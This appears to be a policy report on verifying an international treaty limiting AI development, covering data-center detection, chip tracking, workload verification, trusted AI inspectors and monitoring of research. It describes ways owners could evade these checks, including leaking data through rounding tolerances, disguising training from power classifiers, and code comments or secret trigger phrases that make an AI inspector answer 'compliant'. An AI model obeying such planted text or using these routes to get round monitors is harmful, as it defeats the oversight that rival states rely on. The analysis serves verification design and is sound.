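An AI could help most with finding data centers. Epoch AI usually begins its search with a tip, such as a news report or a company announcement. Its analysts learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, searched Madison County for them, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. An AI monitor could compare every new building in a country with known data centers without waiting for a tip, and repeat the search every few weeks. Since large sites take months or years to build, it would often find them long before any chips were running.

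### Heat and electricity

A satellite photograph may show that a data center exists without showing whether it is running. In an August 2026 image of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, some of the cooling-tower fans on one building had colored traces, suggesting they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats these traces and the finished structure as evidence that the building was operating. Thermal images from drones can also show whether a data center is running, but the drones need access to the airspace.

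Infrared sensors might also find data centers that ordinary cameras miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask, but mentions workarounds such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Heat shows only that a site uses a lot of energy, so an infrared image can't distinguish a training run from a cryptocurrency mine.

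A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. An AI with access to utility records could pick out the flat loads in an entire national grid, but many of them would belong to aluminum smelters, chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of around 10,275 MW.

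Even the number of data centers is uncertain. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Based on these ranges, the number above 1 MW could be anywhere from 335 to 30,000, which is too wide a range to be much use. Koopmanschap and Barten relay a warning that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves. Construction since 2023 has probably raised the true numbers further.

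More efficient chips weaken both signals. Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 MW for its computers, according to Epoch AI. (Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, but this choice usually has little effect on comparisons between chips.) Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW, about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent. A country that had to use less efficient chips would therefore be easier to catch.

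Wasil and colleagues suggest using a facility's energy use to estimate the FLOP it has performed, though they expect this to reveal only large violations. Getting the energy data requires the utility's cooperation or espionage, and an operator with its own generators could avoid the grid entirely. Still, electricity data and satellite images work well together because they fail for different reasons. For example, electricity records would expose a building that looks like a plain warehouse in a photograph but draws 10 MW all night.

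### Sales, customs and financial records

Another approach is to trace the chips that companies have sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of these to named owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

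These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of about a million H100-equivalents, made because Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. That one error was about as large as the entire stock of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing. The *Changelog* puts the correction at around 5% of the total, so the total probably refers to H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

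Epoch AI's analysts did not trace individual chips to their owners. According to its *FAQ*, they estimate total sales and divide them among buyers using company statements, industry research and press reports. Many of the owners grouped under "Other" are probably smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware, so an unnamed owner may have nothing to hide. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. An authority with access to manufacturers' order books could replace many of these estimates with records, which would probably help more than better analysis of public data.

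Even when the owner of AI chips is known, their location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world total. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Its database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The rise suggests that the earlier figure was low because the analysts had searched little of the world. Epoch AI searches mainly for the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

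Anyone hiding a million H100s would probably spread them across many places. A single site with that many chips would be about as large as Colossus 2, while a hundred clusters of 10,000 would each be near the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

Customs and financial data can reveal chip movements that photographs would not show. China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with roughly \$3 billion of smuggled chips. An AI could compare such records for every pair of countries, but customs categories group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, a limitation the World Trade Atlas notes in its own figures.

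Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities, and Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also flag large purchases of AI hardware. This would work well for a \$310 million cluster, but a \$3 million order from a front company would look like an ordinary purchase.

### People who know

A construction worker, an electrician or a neighbor might know about a site that leaves no useful record anywhere else. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and cash rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared \$83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds, and the bank settled the case for \$415 million. An AI treaty might not produce fines large enough to cover such rewards, so its members would have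 to fund them in advance.

Small sites are also harder to expose in this way, because fewer people work there. Intercepted communications add little, since the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Nearby sensors can detect an underground facility by the vibration and noise of its cooling equipment, so an inspector could use them to check a suspected site, but they wouldn't help an AI search a whole country.

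### Following chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority could register each chip at the factory, record every sale and transfer, and have an inspector confirm that the chip was installed in a monitored data center. It could also compare the components a factory uses with the number of chips it declares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much memory, advanced logic and packaging the leading chip designers use. If a factory used enough memory for 100,000 chips but declared 90,000,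 the authority would have a reason to inspect it.

Secret production of AI chips is a minor worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to build a covert factory for frontier chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly for lack of memory. The larger problem is chips that go missing after they leave the factory. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute.

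This experience doesn't refute Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment that chip tracking could work today, because they mean a much stricter system that follows every chip until someone installs it. But it shows which part of a chip's journey that system would have to fix. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

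A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check would test whether it is there. A server at a known place could send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is inconclusive because a poor connection could also cause the delay. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere, or if the chip never goes online, though a registered chip that failed to reply would be a reason to investigate. Location tracking was still a proposal when Wasil and colleagues reviewed it in 2024. They noted that chip-based methods might need further research and that nobody had established how well some of them would work in practice. Through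 2025, no location check prevented smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates.

There is a good argument for tracking chips before any treaty exists. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that rate holds, chips less than a year old will make up around 60% of all AI compute at any time. A year of reliable tracking would therefore cover more than half of the compute the authority would otherwise have to find.

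### What better analysis could add

An AI monitor would mostly help by doing what people already do, on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's staff already use AI tools to search permit databases, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting image-classification methods from nuclear monitoring. Human analysts have to choose which counties to search and which shipments to question, but the monitor could check them all, read permits in every language, and notice when a company with no known data center had bought both chips and industrial chillers. This would probably lower the detection limit to somewhat below 10 MW, though nobody has measured how far. It would also produce many more suspects to investigate, most of them innocent.

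Even a superintelligence couldn't identify hidden chips if the available data didn't distinguish them from other equipment. Suppose one container behind a warehouse holds 100 H100s and an identical container next to it holds refrigeration equipment. Both draw 100 kilowatts around the clock and have the same cooling units outside. If the chips came through a reseller without reliable records and never connect to the internet, the available data on the two containers could be the same. A superintelligence could then only guess from how common each kind of container is, unless it got new evidence, such as an informant's report or an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better or combined sensors could find clusters this small. They also point out that an owner trying to hide could conceal far larger ones, since even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with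 full confidence.

As clusters get smaller, records become more valuable than sensors. If an official registers a chip at the factory, it stays on the list however small the building it ends up in, and the authority will at least know if it goes missing. Chips sold before the list existed have no such record, so the number that stay hidden depends on how many of their owners, sellers and installers are willing to talk.

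## Checking what known chips are used for

A data center can be on the authority's list, use registered chips and admit visitors, and still train an illegal model. The chips that train models also run finished ones, and from outside, a chatbot service looks the same as a forbidden training run. The owner could settle the question by showing inspectors everything, but the weights, code and training data are valuable secrets, and the machines may also hold users' private messages. The owner's word isn't enough, because a cheating owner would give the same assurances.

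Most proposals get around this in roughly the same way. The owner declares what the chips did, and a device records evidence that the owner can't alter later. Inspectors check a random part of the declaration against the evidence, in a place the secrets can't leave. They also add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report that preceded the draft agreement, calls this last step "compute accounting".

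### Recording work without revealing it

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file or find a different file that matches it. An owner can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the file, but can't later pass off a different file as the original.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a data center. A gateway device on every cable to the outside world would hash the contents of the traffic and send the authority only the hashes. A passive optical splitter would give the owner a copy of that signal to confirm that nothing else was going out. The owner would store the original data. The authority could later pick any hash and demand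 the matching data, which would go to a secure facility where the computation would be re-run.

The gateway would also remove places to hide messages. It would overwrite arbitrary numbers in the packet headers with random values that both sides had helped to generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry a hidden message. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built, which matters because governments have no single reliable way to prove that a chip contains no hidden flaw. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in 2025.

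However, a gateway records only what crosses the boundary. A secret training run could still take place inside, and the design is meant to keep its results from getting out. The weakest point is the text that AI models produce. Because of rounding differences, a re-run doesn't always reproduce a model's output exactly, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes results exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

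Nobody has tested the whole device yet. A simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single real link often carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

### Re-running a sample

Re-running everything would take a second data center as large as the first, so inspectors would take a sample. If a share $f$ of the recorded pieces of work is illicit and inspectors re-run $n$ pieces at random, the chance that they hit at least one illicit piece is

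$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Illicit share of the work | 30 pieces re-run | 300 pieces | 3,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the data center's size, but size affects how small a share of the computing inspectors need to detect. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about $2.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 30 days. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, would take up only 0.4% of that, so inspectors would have to re-run around 770 pieces a month for a 95% chance of hitting part of it. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take these chips more than a month.

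The formula assumes that the pieces are equally large, that the owner can't predict which ones inspectors will choose, and that inspectors will recognize an illicit piece if they get one. It also covers only recorded work. If the owner leaves a job out of the records, no sample will contain it, and inspectors could detect it only from the missing chip-hours.

Inspectors also have to decide how closely a re-run must match the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for customers who want to check an AI provider's training and inference, uses two tests. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recorded data, and the recomputed numbers must then agree with the recorded ones within a tolerance that depends on the number format. Inspectors would flag honest work if the tolerance were too tight and could miss cheating if it were too loose.

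### Shavit's protocol for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to check training in particular:

1. At random moments, the firmware (low-level software) on each AI chip pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. On a fixed timetable, the owner could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
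3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner supplies the transcript that led to those weights. The two sides re-run a few short segments on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both have vetted and that has no outside connection. Each segment should end close to the next saved copy.
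5. Programs on the same cluster then check whether the run broke the rules, for instance by using too many FLOP.

A model's weights depend on the whole course of its training, so it should be very hard to invent a false history that ends in the same weights, but nobody has proved that it is hard enough. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test when Shavit wrote, and he left a secure version as an open problem. He suggests partial defenses. Owners could hand over a hash of the data and settings before training starts. They could also generate the starting weights from a short random seed, so that nobody could pass off one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret.

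The number of chips to inspect, $s$, comes from the same sampling formula. In the simple case where the run lasts as long as the inspection period,

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q=\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-kT}\right).$$

$p$ is the desired chance of detection, and $q$ is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. If the run uses $H$ FLOP over $T$ days and each chip performs $a$ FLOP per day, it occupies a fraction $H/(aTC)$ of all $C$ chips. The term in brackets is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot, if chips take $k$ snapshots a day on average. For a 30-day run with an average of one snapshot every ten days, that chance is 95%.

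Shavit applied this to a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lowering the limit to $10^{24}$ FLOP would require about ten times as many, or some 2,300. The imagined chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, not much more than the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report for today's stock.

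Catching an AGI project a month after it finished would be of little use, so Shavit would set the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspect continuously, which requires more inspections. His guarantee of detection covers only runs that use at least twice the threshold. The same chips are also used for climate simulation and other scientific work, so he expected that some would have to stay exempt until someone found a reliable way to recognize training.

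### Reading the power cable

Software on AI chips already reports their power use, temperature and data traffic, and a 2026 classifier by Rahman and Tajdari recognized training from such readings with about 98% accuracy. But the chips' owner controls that software and, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could cheat by replaying the readings from an honest job. So they clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs.

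In one study, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly because each step ends with an update of the weights, which causes a brief dip in power draw. The researchers then disguised training in four ways. Once they had shown the classifier other disguises, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It missed the fourth much more often until they added a rule aimed at it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

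Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned the current draw of the declared work and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, though its learning data included no examples of either. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

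If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the "honest" work, the detector may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem, since comparing a warhead with a reference warhead is useless if the reference isn't genuine. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves.

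The test used one small model on one chip, with disguises that didn't adapt to the detector. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with sensors on all of its 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though an estimate based on one alarm is very rough.

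Inspectors might also try to estimate how much computing took place from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this works poorly on its own. The energy needed for one operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. An owner could declare energy-intensive operations, perform ones that use less energy, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9%.

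If the same 5.9% held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the owner could complete a hidden run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in two days, but a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take more than five years. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers also looked for signs of training in the power draw of a whole site, though they used simulated data.

### People, cameras and slower cables

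Physical access can replace some of this technology. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a data center could count chips, seal the server racks and install cameras to show that nobody had moved a machine or added a cable, but they couldn't see what a chip was computing.

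They could, however, limit what the chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry the text a model produces, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

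A group of 128 H100s could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP by itself in about 91 days, so the cap would not enforce the MIRI draft's limit. The cap would be much more effective against a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, which would take one group 250 years. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the cap.

Good inspectors may also be hard to find. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn \$500,000 to \$3 million.

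### Chips that need permission

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new license. Each chip would have a unique identity and the licensing authority's public key, which can be used to check the authority's digital signature but not to create one. A license would be a short signed message containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance, such as a number of operations. The owner could load it from a memory stick, so the chip would never have to go online.

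The firmware would check that the signature was genuine, that the license was for this chip, and that the license's serial number was higher than the last one's, so that an owner couldn't use the same license twice. It would then add the allowance to a counter, which would run down as the chip worked. At zero the chip would stop, or slow drastically, until the next license arrived. The authority could therefore shut a chip down by withholding its next license, without sending a command that the owner could block.

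An owner might try to install older firmware without the check, reset the counter or steal the authority's private signing key. Engineers could defend against these attacks with firmware that can't be rolled back, a counter in protected memory, and a sealed package that erases the chip's keys when someone opens it. But Shavit notes that hardware specialists generally expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat such protections, and he would rely on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Nvidia set a commercial precedent for restricting chips through firmware when it limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. However, many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to upgrade.

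A license also doesn't restrict what a chip computes, only how much. With a 30-day allowance, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need about 39 such allowances, and the authority could check the site before issuing each one.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would add that check. A secure processor next to each AI chip would save snapshots of its memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips it could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity, and monitoring firmware that could prove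 its own integrity, did not yet exist.

### Six layers of verification

No current method for this is reliable enough on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity | States may not trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
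| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors re-run samples and check that the total adds up | Owners may fake work that passes the check |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
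| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages expose a project | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect owners will probably be able to get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many are still only proposals. The technical layers are also less independent than they look, because network taps and sensors both depend on a trusted cluster where someone can examine secret data.

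The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They suit a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP, but not one of $10^{24}$, which a large cluster could pass in about a day. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of methods they reviewed would need years of research. The 2026 tests have improved the evidence for current sensors, but only on single chips.

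Cost would affect whether states agreed to these checks. Shavit argues that companies would accept a 1% increase in their computing bills much more readily than a 20% increase, but does not settle which is closer to the actual figure.

### An AI inspector that both sides trust

Whichever method inspectors use, someone has to examine secret material and report only a verdict. An ordinary program could check a numerical limit by adding up operations, but applying the MIRI draft's vaguer "materially advance" standard to code takes judgment. A human expert who reads a rival's best training methods will remember them. An AI could read them in a sealed room and output only "compliant" or "not compliant", and the two sides could then wipe its memory.

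Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, which they say would be very useful. It could also read all the code and data at a site, while human inspectors would only have time for a sample.

The chip owner would have to be sure that an inspection disclosed only its verdict. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty can pick out one possibility from a million, so the treaty would have to fix the questions and their number in advance. An innocent owner would also struggle to contest a verdict of "not compliant" without an explanation, but the explanation might reveal the owner's secrets.

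The authority would need to know that the AI had examined the real material and that the approved AI was the one running. Hashes from a gateway or from Shavit's snapshots could help to show the first. For the second, some chips can already block unapproved code and keep data hidden from their owner, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current ones would withstand attacks by a determined state. The AI would also have to resist material written to deceive it, such as a comment hidden in the code telling it to answer "compliant".

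Each side would worry that the other had trained the AI to give false verdicts whenever it saw a secret phrase. They could train it together and verify the training with a protocol like Shavit's. That would confirm how the AI was trained, but not how it would handle unfamiliar material, and testing could not rule out a secret phrase.

This helps explain why Scher and Thiergart say the idea depends on "favorable developments in AI technology". The inspector would have to understand frontier research and be reliable enough for rival governments to stake their security on it. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build today's AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, given a few years of work, but that for much more capable systems this could be as hard as the general problem of giving an AI the right goals. The same difficulty would apply to building an AI inspector,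 so a weak one might be easier to trust but also easier to fool.

A successful ban would also restrict the development of better AI inspectors, unless the treaty made an exception for them. The first AI inspector would therefore probably have a limited role, such as applying the draft's list of approved methods. In that case, one expert from each side would still have to read the secret information about any method not on the list.

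## Monitoring AI research and researchers

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Restricted research is AI research that an agreement forbids because it would advance dangerous capabilities or defeat verification.

A monitor would then have to follow people who read, write code and run small experiments, activities that leave much less evidence than a data center does. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

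### How many chips a new idea needs

Limits on chips would not by themselves hold back all research on algorithms, because some of it needs only small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 techniques used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It uses each technique's original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP to train, would still have allowed about half of the techniques. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about 35 hours, and the MIRI draft would let anyone own twice as many chips without declaring them.

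Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 11 hours.

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The compute used to develop new techniques was rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median technique of 2028 would take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would obstruct research much more. But the researchers he studied had plenty of chips, and he expects that people with few would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

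There is also evidence that small experiments can mislead. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small tests and then fail in large ones. Small tests can also understate an idea's value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and added published estimates for the rest, they could account for a factor of less than 100. They think most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as models grow. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with a transformer cut the compute needed about 8-fold in their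 smallest comparison and an estimated 77-fold at the scale of 2017. A researcher with few chips might therefore mistake a great idea for a modest one and drop it.

This helps a treaty less than it first appears to, because the study's small runs are very small. The factor of less than 100 applies to runs of around $10^{15}$ FLOP, which an H100 can do in about one second. At $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360. Sixteen H100s could complete a run that size in ten days, so a team within the draft's limits could have found most of the past gains. The study doesn't show whether future ideas will need more compute. Its largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and it excludes the newer methods for training models to reason.

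Researchers might also change direction if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. DeepSeek may be an early example of adapting to scarcity. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on worse chips and with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for a comparable Llama model, though some people doubt the reported number.

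### Earlier attempts to restrict research

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, federal agencies can forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. They have issued hundreds of such orders on patents related to cryptography.

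Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to AI, since in both fields private researchers produce ideas and code that anyone can copy. It is also the least encouraging parallel. The US government classed encryption as a military article and used export rules to hold back its private use, but abandoned this approach in 1996. Daniel Bernstein's court challenge reached an appeals court but ended without a binding precedent. Someone who learned how a nuclear bomb works still needed rare material to build one, which gave nuclear secrecy an advantage that neither AI nor cryptography shares.

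Scientists and governments have restricted research before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but it didn't forbid doing that research with other money. Scher presents these cases as precedents for a research ban, but doesn't claim that a ban would be easy.

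Governments can also pay AI researchers to leave the field for other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers \$1 million a year each, which is within the range of current salaries for senior engineers, would cost \$5 billion a year.

### How many people to watch

The figure of 5,000 is one of several that Scher and colleagues give for the group a treaty might have to follow.

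| Who counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building frontier models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An authority could keep track of that many people, though doing so would somewhat restrict their freedom of inquiry. The narrow definitions work only as long as few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues concede that an alternative approach to machine intelligence might need only ordinary computers and a few researchers, who might never have worked for an AI company.

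Most people would obey a ban, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Applying that range to the staff of the leading companies gives the equivalent of 50 to 500 researchers. That is about the size of the critical group in the table, but these researchers would be scattered and have to work without large clusters.

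### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher cataloged 28 mechanisms that could help to verify a research ban and sorted them by target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, checks before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reading queries to AI models, reviewing training code |
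| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Securing the weights of models that can do AI research |

High-risk organizations are those whose permitted work resembles prohibited work. OpenAI, for instance, could keep selling access to its existing models but could not develop better ones. The order of mechanisms within each group reflects Scher's informal weighing of costs and benefits rather than tests. Five of the 28 mechanisms, such as teaching researchers the rules, don't verify anything directly.

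### What an AI could read

Scher ranks AI code review first among the checks on declared organizations. The AI would read a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what matters for compliance, such as a file containing a new training algorithm. Programmers already use automatic tools to search code for bugs and security flaws, and engineers could adapt some of these.

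Outside inspectors would need proof that the review covered all the code, and a company could try to trick the AI in the same ways it might trick an AI inspector at a data center. The AI would face hard cases even in an honest company. The draft counts more efficient ways of running a model as algorithmic progress, so an engineer who halves the cost of running a chatbot might be improving a legal product and doing restricted research at the same time. An employee could also work out a forbidden algorithm on a private laptop. To address this, Scher proposes monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where phones are banned.

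The monitor could also read users' prompts to AI models, the models' answers and any tools the models used, and flag conversations that look like restricted research. AI companies already screen conversations for banned uses, such as help with weapons. Anthropic runs a related system on its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that the system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people.

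Those numbers suggest that an AI can read research work on a large scale and pass very little of it to humans. They don't measure how much the AI missed. Anthropic also wanted its monitor to succeed, while a treaty's monitor would face users who disguised forbidden questions as permitted ones. Scher expects it would be easy to add AI research to the list of banned uses, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything. The screening would also miss any work done on undeclared chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

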